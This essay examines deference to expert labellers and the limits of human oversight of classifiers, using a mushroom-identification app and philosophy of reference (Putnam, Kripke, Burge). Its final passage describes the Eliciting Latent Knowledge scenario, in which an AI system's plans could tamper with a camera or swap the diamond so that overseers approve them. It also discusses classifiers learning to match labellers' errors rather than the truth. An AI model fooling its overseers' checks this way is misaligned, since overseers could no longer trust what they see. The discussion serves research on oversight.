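# Deference to expert labellers and the limits of human oversight of AI classifiers

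## What does it mean to oversee a classifier whose labels you cannot check?

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Doctors use classifiers to diagnose disease, astronomers to identify objects in the sky, and linguists to separate favourable from unfavourable writing. Most classifiers depend on labels, which are the categories that a person, an instrument or another system has assigned to cases. Whoever or whatever supplies a label is a labeller.

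Some person or body is also responsible for the classifier, such as a regulator who approves it or a hospital board that buys it. This overseer often cannot label the cases. A hospital board cannot read a scan for tumours, so it relies on radiologists. This reliance is called deference, which means accepting a label because of who or what supplied it, without checking the case oneself.

Suppose an official at a food-safety agency must decide whether to approve a phone app that classifies wild mushrooms as edible or deadly. A company trained the app's classifier on photographs that mycologists (scientists who study fungi) had labelled. The official knows nothing about mushrooms. She can use the words "death cap" and mean the same species that a mycologist means, but photographs of death caps and harmless field mushrooms look much alike to her. If someone swapped the two labels, she would not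 notice.

### How the company trains and scores the classifier

Say the company has 5,000 labelled photographs. It sets aside 1,000 and trains the classifier on the other 4,000. For each training photograph, the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means "deadly". A training program compares the score with the mycologists' label and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its next score for that photograph is closer to the label. After many passes through the 4,000 photographs, the scores and labels mostly match. The program uses only the photographs and labels, and never tests whether a mushroom is poisonous.

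A good match on the training photographs proves little, because a classifier can fit the peculiarities of individual pictures. So the company runs the finished classifier on the 1,000 photographs that it held back. It picks a threshold (any score above 0.5 counts as "deadly") and compares the results with the labels. Here the labels serve as the reference standard, the labels that count as correct when someone trains or scores a classifier. Engineers often call them "ground truth". The company sends the official this table:

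| | Label: deadly | Label: edible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: deadly | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Classifier: edible | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. It flagged 90 of 100 deadly mushrooms, so the rate is 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all cases on which the classifier and the label match, here 945 of 1,000, or 94.5 per cent. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the detection rate "sensitivity". It uses "specificity" for the share of harmless cases that a test correctly leaves unflagged, which is 95 per cent for the mushroom app.

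Accuracy is the figure that a company is most likely to advertise, and it can badly mislead. An app that labelled every photograph "edible" would score 90 per cent on this test without detecting a single deadly mushroom. If the company lowers the threshold so that the classifier flags 99 of the deadly mushrooms but also 180 of the edible ones, accuracy drops to 81.9 per cent, yet the number of deadly mushrooms missed falls from ten to one. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of Danish fungus records for testing classifiers, includes a test that penalises mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one much more heavily than the reverse, because the first error can kill, while the second at worst leaves someone without mushrooms to eat.

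A forager also cares how often an "edible" verdict is wrong. Of the 865 mushrooms the classifier labelled edible, ten were deadly, or about one in 87. That figure depends on the mix of mushrooms as well as on the classifier. If deadly species made up a fifth of what people pick, and both rates stayed the same, about one "edible" verdict in 39 would be wrong. The rates are also only estimates. In a worked example from the FDA, a test detects 44 of 51 people with a condition, or 86.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.3 to 93.2 per cent. The same calculation for the mushroom classifier's 90 out of 100 gives a range of about 83 to 94 per cent.

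Every count in the table comes from comparing the classifier's output with a label. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) observe in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* that developers usually score a classifier only on a held-back part of the original data. This makes a systematic flaw in the labels hard to spot. If the mycologists had labelled one deadly species as edible throughout the 5,000 photographs, a classifier that repeated their mistake would be scored as correct each time.

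### Where an overseer can act

The official can intervene at four points: when the company defines the categories, when it chooses the labellers, when it presents the test results, and when the app gives an answer to an individual user. She has to do something different at each point.

The company must choose its categories before anyone labels a photograph. If the only choices are "edible" and "deadly", neither fits a mushroom that causes a day of vomiting, or one whose safety nobody knows. Makers of real datasets have had to decide how to label such species. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's public dataset *Mushroom* (1987) contains 8,124 descriptions of hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, all drawn from a field guide. The guide sorted species into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and so not recommended. The dataset merges the last group into the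 poisonous one. Picek and colleagues likewise labelled inedible species as poisonous, reasoning that these can also make people seriously ill. In both datasets, "poisonous" means something close to "do not eat", and a toxicologist might draw the line elsewhere.

To judge such a decision, the official needs to know what the app is for and which mistake matters most. She does not need to recognise a mushroom, but someone has to tell her that doubtful species exist. Developers rarely bring experts in this early. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that mentioned experts or non-experts, and found that experts mostly supplied data, with only four instances in which they helped to formulate the problem.

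An official choosing labellers has to know who is competent, or at least how to find out. Published research is a poor model for this. Díaz and Smith found that 51 of 112 publications gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert. Geiger and colleagues looked at 45 papers that apparently used newly gathered human labels and found that 19 gave no information about who had done the labelling.

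The possible labellers of mushroom pictures differ a good deal. According to *Danish Fungi 2020* (2021), more than 3,300 volunteers contribute to the Atlas of Danish Fungi, and experts have validated many of their records. Picek and colleagues drew on the same atlas and added a test set of 2,041 observations with species names from DNA sequencing. By contrast, *Using deep convolutional neural networks to classify poisonous and edible mushrooms* (2022) used 450 pictures, 90 of them held back, from internet searches for the scientific names on two checklists. One listed edible Chinese species and came from the health ministry, and the other listed poisonous species. A label from this process is right only if the checklist is right and whoever posted the picture named the mushroom correctly. The official can follow that reasoning without any mycology if someone tells her where the labels came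 from.

Judging the test results takes some statistics and a habit of asking where numbers come from. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers of medical devices, lists such questions. The agency asks how the maker established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how the maker handled equivocal or missing results. Where clinicians supplied the labels, it asks for their grading protocol and the information they had. It also asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for instance because they come from different hospitals, and whether the developers had access to the test data. Picek and colleagues trained on records up to the end of 2021 and tested on records from 2023, so that the test resembles use on mushrooms that have yet to appear.

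The official must also choose which result to look at. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* covers three phone apps and 78 specimens from 2020 and 2021, with an expert mycologist's identification as the reference standard. Picture Mushroom did best overall, correctly identifying 49 per cent of specimens, compared with 35 per cent for Mushroom Identificator. But Mushroom Identificator came out ahead on death caps, with 67 per cent. The margins of error were very wide, so neither ranking is secure. Still, an official who asked only for the overall figure would not learn that the ranking might be different for the species most likely to kill.

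Reviewing single outputs looks like the most direct form of oversight, but it demands the most knowledge. Someone on the official's staff would look at a forager's photograph, see the verdict "edible", and confirm or overrule it. A reviewer who cannot identify the mushroom can only repeat the verdict or guess. The app may also hide clues that a layperson could use. According to the news report *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, such apps compute a ranked list of probabilities but display only one name. The official could require the company to show how uncertain the app is and to pass uncertain cases to a mycologist. Whether reviewers would then catch the errors is an empirical question, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats human review as one more check whose reliability needs proof.

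### Why an overseer cannot check a label

So far, the official's problem is that she lacks the skill to interpret the photograph. Training, a second mycologist or an instrument such as a DNA sequencer would help, though each shifts her reliance to a new source. Sometimes no single expert has enough skill either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that cross several specialisms, where each specialist may be unable to give the right answer but can reliably rule out a wrong one. For example, a specialist in one genus might say only that a specimen does not belong to it. Enough such answers make it possible to estimate a system's accuracy.

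An overseer with the skill to check labels may still lack access to the data. The company may treat its photographs as a trade secret and hand over only the table of counts. In other fields, privacy law prevents access to the files, or the law forbids people to possess the material at all. Data are often unavailable even in open research. Of the 45 papers with new labels that Geiger and colleagues examined, only five included a link to the dataset. The remedies are legal and institutional, such as a power to inspect or an examiner with special permission. To test the classifier without the company's files, the official could also commission new photographs and have her own mycologists label them, but this approach doesn't work in fields where the cases themselves are off limits.

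Even with a good mycologist, an official would need a lot of time to check every label. The full *FungiTastic* collection has about 350,000 observations. At one minute each, checking them would take some 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. It is more sensible to check a sample, but the choice of sample matters. The FDA describes two sound designs for cases where the reference standard is too costly to apply to everyone. Investigators can apply it to a random subset of all cases, or to every case on which the new test and a cheaper comparison method disagree, plus a random sample of the cases on which they agree. The second design needs that random sample because the two methods can agree and both be wrong. Under either design, investigators must adjust their estimates for how they picked the cases, since the simple formulas for detection and false positive rates can give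 biased results.

Finally, the answer may not be observable yet. For example, feeling well six hours after eating a mushroom does not show that it is safe. Death caps contain amatoxins, which destroy the liver, and according to *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026), symptoms take eight to ten hours to appear on average, and in rare cases 24 to 36. Vomiting and diarrhoea then last for up to two days. After that, the symptoms fade and the patient seems to recover while the damage to the liver and kidneys gets worse, so feeling better on the third day may not be a sign of safety either.

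More skill, access or staff would not get the official that answer any sooner. The official can wait for the outcome or find an earlier sign that stands in for it, but choosing that sign also takes expertise. Dimitrova and colleagues summarise a study of 698 patients in Slovakia in which a urine test for the toxins tracked the severity of poisoning between 6 and 47 hours after the meal and missed no cases. The corresponding blood test had no diagnostic value.

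### Deferring to the labellers and deferring to the classifier

If the official approves the app, she defers twice, first to a labeller and then to the classifier. She accepts that a photograph in the company's collection shows a death cap because a mycologist labelled it so. Later, when a forager photographs a mushroom in a wood and the app returns "edible", her approval lets that answer stand, although no mycologist has seen the mushroom.

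Deferring to the classifier requires an extra assumption, that whatever pattern it learned from old photographs also holds in new ones. This assumption can be false even if every label is correct. The FDA mentions skin photographs in which a ruler lies beside the melanomas, and a classifier trained on them can learn to rely on the ruler. The same could happen with a mushroom classifier if mycologists photographed only their deadly specimens next to a ruler.

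A classifier trained on experts' labels can still often disagree with the experts about rare species. Experts had labelled all the species in the data of Picek and colleagues, including 2,427 with fewer than five training observations each. The best method they tried in 2024 named these rare species correctly 21.8 per cent of the time, against about 70 per cent for the best classifier on the main test set. A mycologist who meets an unfamiliar specimen can also ask to see the base of the stem or decline to answer, whereas a classifier with two categories assigns one of them to every photograph unless its makers add an "unknown" option.

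The classifier can also be right where the labeller made a mistake, but the table of counts will record this as the classifier's error. The FDA warns more generally that a new test will agree poorly with the method used for comparison if it is better than that method, and may also agree poorly if it is worse. Statistics applied to the disagreements cannot show whether the new test is better or worse.

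## How can people pick out a kind without knowing what makes something a member of it?

The food-safety official cannot recognise a death cap, but when she asks a mycologist whether a photograph shows one, they are both talking about the same species. This is odd if a word refers to whatever matches the speaker's idea. Her idea is of a pale mushroom that kills people, and several species fit it, so her question should cover all of them.

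Philosophers have discussed this question since the seventeenth century, often using gold as the example. A kind is a category whose members belong together for some reason, and its essence is what makes something a member. The essence of gold is atomic number 79, which means that every atom has 79 protons in its nucleus. People mined, traded and faked gold for thousands of years before anyone knew this.

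### Locke's two essences

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), gave the word "essence" two senses. The real essence of gold is the arrangement of its invisibly small parts, which produces the qualities people observe. The nominal essence is the idea people attach to the word "gold", which for Locke was a yellow, malleable body of a certain weight that melts and survives fire. The two essences coincide in a triangle, because enclosing a space with three lines both defines the figure and gives it its other properties, but they differ in gold, whose real essence he thought could not be known. *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of the *Essay*, compares human knowledge of nature to that of a countryman looking at the Strasbourg clock, who sees the hand move and hears the hour strike but knows nothing of the wheels inside.

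Locke argued that because people do not know real essences, they must sort things by nominal ones. He accepted the awkward consequence that whether something is gold can depend on who is speaking. If a lump had every other quality of gold but shattered under the hammer, it would be gold to someone whose idea of gold leaves out malleability, but not to someone whose idea includes it. He considered the case realistic, since goldsmiths sometimes came across gold as brittle as glass.

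Locke also considered the view that later philosophers would adopt, that a name can stand for whatever has a certain real essence, even if nobody knows what that essence is. He imagined that one of Adam's children brings home a glittering lump, and Adam names the stuff *zahab*. At first Adam's idea of *zahab* includes only hardness, a yellow colour and great weight. Then he beats the lump and finds that it bends without breaking, and later he finds that it melts. Each new property belongs in the definition as much as the earlier ones, and there is no end to them. Two people who had discovered different properties would also mean different things by the word. Locke wrote that people make the name stand for the unknown essence to escape these problems, but he thought this was useless, because if nobody knows the real essence of gold, nobody can tell which lumps have it.

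In his complaint, Locke confused what a word refers to with how people can tell whether it applies to a given lump. He was right that an unknown essence can't help them tell. But the word might still refer to things with that essence, and in the 1970s two American philosophers argued that such words work this way.

### Putnam on elms, gold and water

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam attacked two assumptions that he found in most earlier theories. One is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both assumptions hold, two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things. Putnam looked for cases in which two such people use a word for different things.

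Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He thought of both as, roughly, common trees that shed their leaves. His word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, so he would have been wrong if he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech.

Putnam used a thought experiment to argue that no hidden difference in his mind made "elm" and "beech" refer to different trees. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like this one except that its people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. His double there is identical to him molecule for molecule, but refers to beeches when he says "elm". Since the two men's heads are exactly alike, the difference in what they refer to must come from something outside their heads.

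Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some have the job of testing whether a metal is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but only the testers need to know how to test for gold, because the others can rely on them. The community as a whole therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, and complained that philosophers had treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone. He conjectured that every language has some words of this sort, but offered no survey of languages as evidence. "Water" became one only with the rise of chemistry, and "chair" is not one, because everybody can recognise a chair.

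His most famous example does not rely on experts. On a second version of Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet can tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings about the stuff they call "water". Putnam held that Oscar nevertheless refers to H2O and his double to XYZ, and that their scientists would have taken about fifty years to discover the difference.

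He explained this by describing how people teach such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is water". From then on the word applies to anything that is the same liquid as the sample, however much science it takes to find out what is. But the sample sets the standard only if it is the same liquid as most of what the community already calls water, so if the glass happens to hold gin, the speaker does not intend "water" to mean gin.

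On this account, Locke's brittle lump is gold if it is the same metal as ordinary gold, whatever anyone's idea of gold includes. Putnam applied the point to Archimedes. Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test of his day but would fail a modern laboratory's tests. He would have called it gold and been wrong. Putnam answered the objection that we have no right to say so by arguing that Archimedes could have come to agree. For example, the piece might have separated into two metals when he melted it. He would then have had his own reason to doubt that it was gold, without knowing any modern theory.

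Twin Earth has drawn many objections because it relies on judgements about a situation nobody has been in. John Searle argued that people who learned about XYZ could just as well keep using "water" for anything with the familiar properties. Putnam had already conceded part of this. He held that two samples are the same liquid if they share their important properties, and that what is important depends on people's interests, so someone who uses XYZ as water might sometimes call it water. He added that if both liquids had been plentiful on Earth, it would be correct to say that there are two kinds of water. The elm example holds up better because it doesn't depend on judgements about strange liquids. People rely on the division of linguistic labour whenever they order a shrub by name without being able to pick it out at the garden centre.

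### Kripke on naming a kind and passing the name on

Saul Kripke independently came to similar conclusions in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from January 1970. He began with the names of people. A man in the street may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, and still use the name to refer to Feynman. A more detailed description can fit the wrong person. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know one thing about him, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the proof. If "Gödel" meant "whoever proved the theorem", everyone who used the name would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it was clear that they would have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

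Kripke explained reference through the history of a name's use instead of through descriptions. The teaching handout *Kripke's theory of reference* summarizes his view that a use of a name refers to a thing if a chain of properly linked uses leads back to an initial "baptism", when someone gave the thing its name. Names for kinds work in much the same way. People name a kind using samples, and others learn the name from them. Speakers later in the chain can refer to the kind without having a sample or an accurate description of it.

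DeRosset (2011) stresses, in notes on Kripke, that the description someone uses to fix a word's reference does not become the word's meaning. Someone might introduce "gold" as the yellow metal in a certain stream. Kripke asks what would happen if the yellow turned out to be an optical illusion, caused by the air around the mines, and the metal were really blue. Newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that it does not exist. Something can also look like a member of a kind without being one. Iron pyrites looks like gold to the untrained eye but is a different substance, and an animal with a tiger's stripes and shape that proved on examination to be a reptile would not be a tiger.

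One gap in this picture is that any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A death cap on a table is also an *Amanita* (the genus), a fungus and a living thing, and pointing at it doesn't show which of these is meant. People usually add a hint such as "this species" or "this liquid". A classifier gets labelled photographs without such a hint, so it is harder to say which kind the photographs single out for it.

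The other gap is that a word's reference can change as it passes along the chain, even if no speaker intends it to. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, although every speaker meant to use it as earlier speakers had. What a word refers to must therefore depend on how the present community uses it as well as on where it came from.

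### Burge's patient

Putnam's speakers know too little about elms, whereas Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), described a man with a false belief about arthritis. The man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his leg.

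Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body, history and sensations, in a society where doctors and other speakers use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. When he says the same sentence there, he says something true. He also has a different belief, because nobody in that society has a word for arthritis in our sense, and he has had no chance to acquire the idea. A person's beliefs, as well as what his words refer to, therefore depend partly on how other people use those words.

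When the doctor corrects him, Burge's patient gives up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. This counts against the objection that he had a private notion of arthritis all along and that the doctor merely corrected his vocabulary. If he had such a notion, he could say that he had been right about his thigh and had only used the wrong word. By the same reasoning, an official who thinks that all death caps are white has a false belief about death caps, which are usually greenish. A mycologist can correct her because they are talking about the same thing.

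### Reasoning with a word, recognising instances and stating the essence

Putnam held that a speaker must know something about a kind to have acquired the word for it, but not much. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger". English speakers must know that tigers typically have stripes and must be able to tell a tiger from a leopard, but nobody expects them to tell an elm from a beech. How much a speaker must know depends on the culture and the subject. Putnam imagined a people whose language did require speakers to tell the two trees apart, and who would say that a man who confused them did not know the words.

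What the bar mostly secures is the ability to reason with the word. The official can infer that if a specimen is a death cap, then it is a fungus, a forager should not eat it, and an app that labels it "edible" has made a dangerous error. She can do all this without being able to recognise a death cap in a photograph or to say what makes a mushroom a member of the species. These abilities come apart in other ways too:

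| | Reasons with the word | Recognises instances | States the essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official, on death caps | Yes | No | No |
| Archimedes, on gold | Yes | Usually | No |
| A pupil who has memorised "atomic number 79" but has never handled gold | Yes | No | Yes |

Experts can also recognize members of a kind without being able to state a rule that picks them out. The standard example is chick sexing. Hatcheries want to separate females, which will lay eggs, from males within about a day of hatching, when the two look alike from the outside. A sexer opens the chick's vent, the hole through which it excretes, and looks at a tiny structure inside. Skilled sexers sort hundreds of chicks an hour and are nearly always right. They traditionally learned through long practice beside someone who corrected them, and philosophers have often described them as experts who cannot say what they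 see.

Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested the story in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). They interviewed and watched a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks, and worked out where to look and what to look for. At one spot, males have a bulge, while females are flat or hollow. The researchers then showed 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult shapes, to people with no experience. These beginners were right 60.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. After short instructions explaining the rule, they judged the same photographs in a different order and got 84 per cent right. A group of professional sexers scored 72 per cent.

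After the instructions, the beginners also tended to get the same photographs wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The professionals do far better than 72 per cent in a hatchery, where they can turn and squeeze the chicks and unusual shapes are less common than in the photographs. The result therefore does not mean that a page of instructions can replace years of training. But it is evidence against the idea that the skill cannot be put into words. Generations of sexers had worked without a clear statement of the rule, and somebody found one by asking the right questions and watching closely. An overseer who hears that an expert "just sees it" should not assume that nobody could explain more.

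Even the rule about the bulge is only a way of recognising males. A chick is male because of its biology, including its sex chromosomes, so a male with an odd-shaped vent is still male. If a sexer puts him in the wrong box, he will grow into a cockerel anyway. The hatchery can therefore find out whether the sexer was right without learning to examine vents.

### Kinds that have no single essence

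Gold is a convenient example because every atom of it has the same number of protons. Many categories that matter to doctors, farmers and regulators are less uniform. The classic example is jade, a word that, as Putnam noted, people use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The two feel much the same but differ chemically. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. An expert who labels every sample of either mineral "jade" is using the word correctly, but the label leaves out which mineral it is, which a chemist would want to know.

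Diseases vary in the same way. The many symptoms of tuberculosis have a common cause. Putnam observed that cases of some other diseases turned out to share only their symptoms, and that for others nobody yet knew whether there was a common cause. He did not claim that the members of every kind share a hidden structure. If the samples turn out to share none, membership depends on surface features.

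The philosopher Richard Boyd worked out a position between these extremes. On his view, many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of a common cause, and no single property is necessary. Members of an animal species, for example, resemble one another in anatomy, colouring and behaviour because they share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. An albino tiger with three legs lacks properties that most tigers have, but the same processes produced it. Putnam had hinted at something similar in *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), where he wrote of kinds whose normal characteristics are "held together" by deep-lying mechanisms.

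Boyd's view allows for genuine borderline cases. Two populations of mushrooms may be partway through splitting into separate species, and still interbreeding somewhat. If two mycologists label an intermediate specimen differently, perhaps neither is mistaken. A third mycologist could break the tie and give the dataset a single label, but would not uncover a fact that the other two had missed.

### Categories that people make

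Some categories depend on a decision. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of import duty, although botanists class them as fruits. No discovery about tomatoes could have shown this ruling to be false, but a later court or legislature could have changed it. Similarly, EU law counts carrots as fruit in at least one legal sense.

Here experts partly decide what belongs in a category, as well as reporting it. The previous section described a public dataset whose makers placed mushrooms of unknown edibility in the class "poisonous". That was a choice about risk, whereas whether a species contains a toxin is a matter of fact, which someone can get wrong. A single label can contain both kinds of judgment, and an official who sees only the word "poisonous" cannot separate the factual claim from the choice about risk.

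Philosophers have often required natural kinds to be independent of human thought. Ereshefsky, in *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility*, argues that this excludes too much. Sociologists study racial categories that exist only because of what people believe and do, yet they can measure how those beliefs affect illness and death. Chemists study synthetic compounds that would not exist without chemists. Ereshefsky proposes a test based on the links a classification makes between properties, such as the link between gold's atomic number of 79 and its ability to conduct electricity. A classification is one of natural kinds if evidence could defeat at least some of these links, and investigators have tested those links well without defeating them.

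The test rules out a category whose features are connected only by legislation. Ereshefsky borrows an example from the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in which a government decrees that every permanent resident must be able to swim 100 metres. Sociologists would not need to investigate whether permanent residents can swim, because the decree makes the connection. But if researchers later studied permanent residents' incomes, the category would also contain a link that evidence could disprove. The Canadian hundred-dollar bill involves both decided and discovered facts from the start, since the Bank of Canada decides which pieces of plastic count as one, but economists have to find out how many are in circulation.

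One objection is that the test counts almost any category as a natural kind. For example, the claim that tall people are on average worse at limbo dancing is testable, so "tall person" could be a natural kind. Ereshefsky accepts this, provided that scientists actually investigate the category. This would be a serious drawback in an account of nature's underlying structure, but Ereshefsky disclaims that aim and asks only which classifications help people to investigate the world.

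Khalidi's own view is stricter, since he requires the properties of a natural kind to be causally linked. Ereshefsky replies that parts of microbiology, astrophysics and quantum physics make good use of kinds whose properties are merely correlated. Laura Franklin-Hall suggests that natural kinds are the groupings that would serve both actual inquirers and inquirers with somewhat different aims and abilities. Ereshefsky objects that nobody can check what these imaginary inquirers would pick out.

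Ereshefsky's test is useful to an overseer because she can ask a labeller what evidence would make them change a label or redraw a category. A mycologist can answer that a DNA sequence would. If the labeller can only answer that a new instruction from head office would, the label records a policy, and the overseer should judge it as a policy.

### Who gets to be an expert?

In Putnam's division of linguistic labour (DoLL), people who know less rely on experts, such as botanists and metallurgists, who earn their role through knowledge. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology*, objects that this idealises real communities. He argues that people can also come to control the use of a word through office or their place in a social hierarchy.

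The tomato case supports the point about office, because the judges' authority over the legal word came from their position. Engelhardt asks the reader to imagine that dozens of scholars understood the question better than any of the judges and convinced nearly everyone, and that lobbyists had bribed the court. Tax officials would still have followed the court.

Engelhardt argues that if a community's norms make it appropriate for one group to correct everyone else's use of a word, others defer to that group about the word. In societies shaped by patriarchy and white supremacy, he says, such norms allow men to correct women, and white people to correct others, about nearly all words. As evidence, he cites "mansplaining", in which a man explains to a woman something she knows better than he does. It follows that socially dominant speakers, who may know less, do much to determine what words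 mean.

This second argument is weaker than the first. One of Engelhardt's examples is of men who are not gynaecologists correcting female gynaecologists about the word "vulva". If these men fixed the word's meaning, their corrections would be right. The example is outrageous because the gynaecologists are right and the men are wrong, so the gynaecologists must still have authority over the word. A social licence to correct people does not include the power to decide what a word refers to. The argument is stronger for words such as "race", where there may be no independent kind for the experts to be right about.

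Burge's writings also contain a reply. He held that the most competent speakers lead because they can persuade others, in ways open to dispute and checking. He knew that speakers sometimes lead through status and charm instead, but he treated this as an exception. Engelhardt also anticipates the response that a theory of how words get their meanings can be correct even if its examples are too optimistic. He answers that the link between deference and knowledge seems essential to these theories, and that anyone who takes it for granted will overlook the places where it fails and so do nothing to repair them.

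*Disagreement and Deference* (Friend and Ludlow, 2003) presents an invented conversation about whether deference has to be earned. Harvey, a student, says it does. To defer to one friend about what is "cool", he must have noticed that another friend uses the word differently and must have some reason to prefer the first. Calliope replies that deference might be automatic. Evolution could have given every medical expert a pointed head and everyone else an instinct to trust pointed heads. She adds that even earned deference need not involve argument, because a castaway who builds a radio out of coconuts has shown his companions that he knows some science. Harvey answers that the radio shows the man knows science, but not that he has authority over what words mean.

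The Calliope example shows that a community could successfully defer to people with pointed heads without anyone in it having a reason to. But if pointed heads stopped being a sign of knowledge, nobody would notice. An overseer who picks labellers by job title alone is in a similar position and needs another way to judge their competence.

### A fixed meaning and a false label

Suppose a tired mycologist types "death cap" under a photograph of a harmless field mushroom, and the official accepts the label, as she accepts all the others. Her word "death cap" still refers to the species, because of generations of mycologists and their specimens, so the label is false. Her deference doesn't make it correct, since a labelling mistake can't change what species a mushroom belongs to.

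Deferring to others about what a word means therefore needs different support from deferring to them about a particular case. The official can rely on the whole community of speakers for the meaning of "death cap", so she still has that meaning even if one expert is careless. But when she accepts a label on photograph 312, she depends on whoever looked at it. Locke's complaint still applies here, because knowing that the word names a species with a nature of its own does not help her with the photograph.

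Experts can also all agree on a label and be wrong. In Putnam's story, every competent person on Earth in 1750 would have called a glass of XYZ "water", and they would all have been mistaken. Individual labels can be false even when an authority defines the category. The Supreme Court could decide that tomatoes are vegetables for import duty, but a customs clerk who writes "tomatoes" on a crate of apples is still wrong.

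## What does a classifier learn from labels its overseers cannot check?

Any sample belongs to many kinds at once, so pointing at a death cap and giving it a name does not settle whether the name stands for death caps or for fungi in general. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as", because the speaker could be naming the sample as either. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny stated it with an echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. The same problem arises when a company trains a classifier, because each labelled photograph is a sample of many kinds.

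Devitt and Sterelny answered that the speaker must have some true description in mind, such as "that animal species". But then the speaker must already have the words "animal species", presumably through another description, and it is hard to see where the first descriptions came from. Children also learn "dog" before "animal". *Is There a "Qua Problem" for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* (2021) argues that the problem is an illusion and that causal contact with samples can be enough. This might work because some properties explain others. Being a cat explains why an animal has whiskers, hunts and looks as it does, whereas being a mammal explains only a few of the features a speaker notices, so "cat" would refer to cats rather than to mammals in general.

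Even if this works for cats, it helps little with "deadly". Death caps and deadly webcaps belong to different genera and contain different toxins, so deadly mushrooms share no hidden property that explains how they all look. Nothing in training steers the classifier toward explanatory properties either. The program only moves the classifier's scores closer to the labels, so the classifier can learn any pattern that reproduces them.

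### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose the company's mycologist labels from photographs alone. Death caps grow out of a sac at the base of the stem, which field mushrooms lack. The table lists four photographs from the training set and two that foragers might take later.

| Photograph | In the training set? | Deadly? | Would the mycologist call it deadly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap, whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
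| Destroying angel, whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Field mushroom, whole | Yes | No | No |
| Chanterelle, whole | Yes | No | No |
| Death cap, cut off above the sac | No | Yes | No |
| Paddy straw mushroom, an edible Asian species that resembles a young death cap | No | No | Yes |

A classifier could follow the rule "flag what is deadly" or the rule "flag what the mycologist would call deadly". Both rules match every label in the first four rows, so those labels don't favor either one. The rules give different answers in the last two rows, where following the second could kill the forager who has the cut death cap.

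Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the mycologist mislabelled 40 of the 4,000 training photographs, a classifier that followed the first rule perfectly would disagree with 40 labels, and one that followed the second would disagree with none. If 10 of the 1,000 held-back labels were also wrong, the first classifier would score 99 per cent and the second 100, so the official's results would favour the wrong rule.

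Real classifiers follow neither rule exactly, and what they learn depends on the kind of mistakes the labeller makes. A classifier can reproduce a tired mycologist's random mistakes only by memorising individual photographs, but it can easily learn a habit of labelling every cut death cap "edible". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, citing evidence that neural networks fit simple patterns first and experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors but not all.

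### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, studied a harder version of this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, computes what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still seems to be there at the end. But some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

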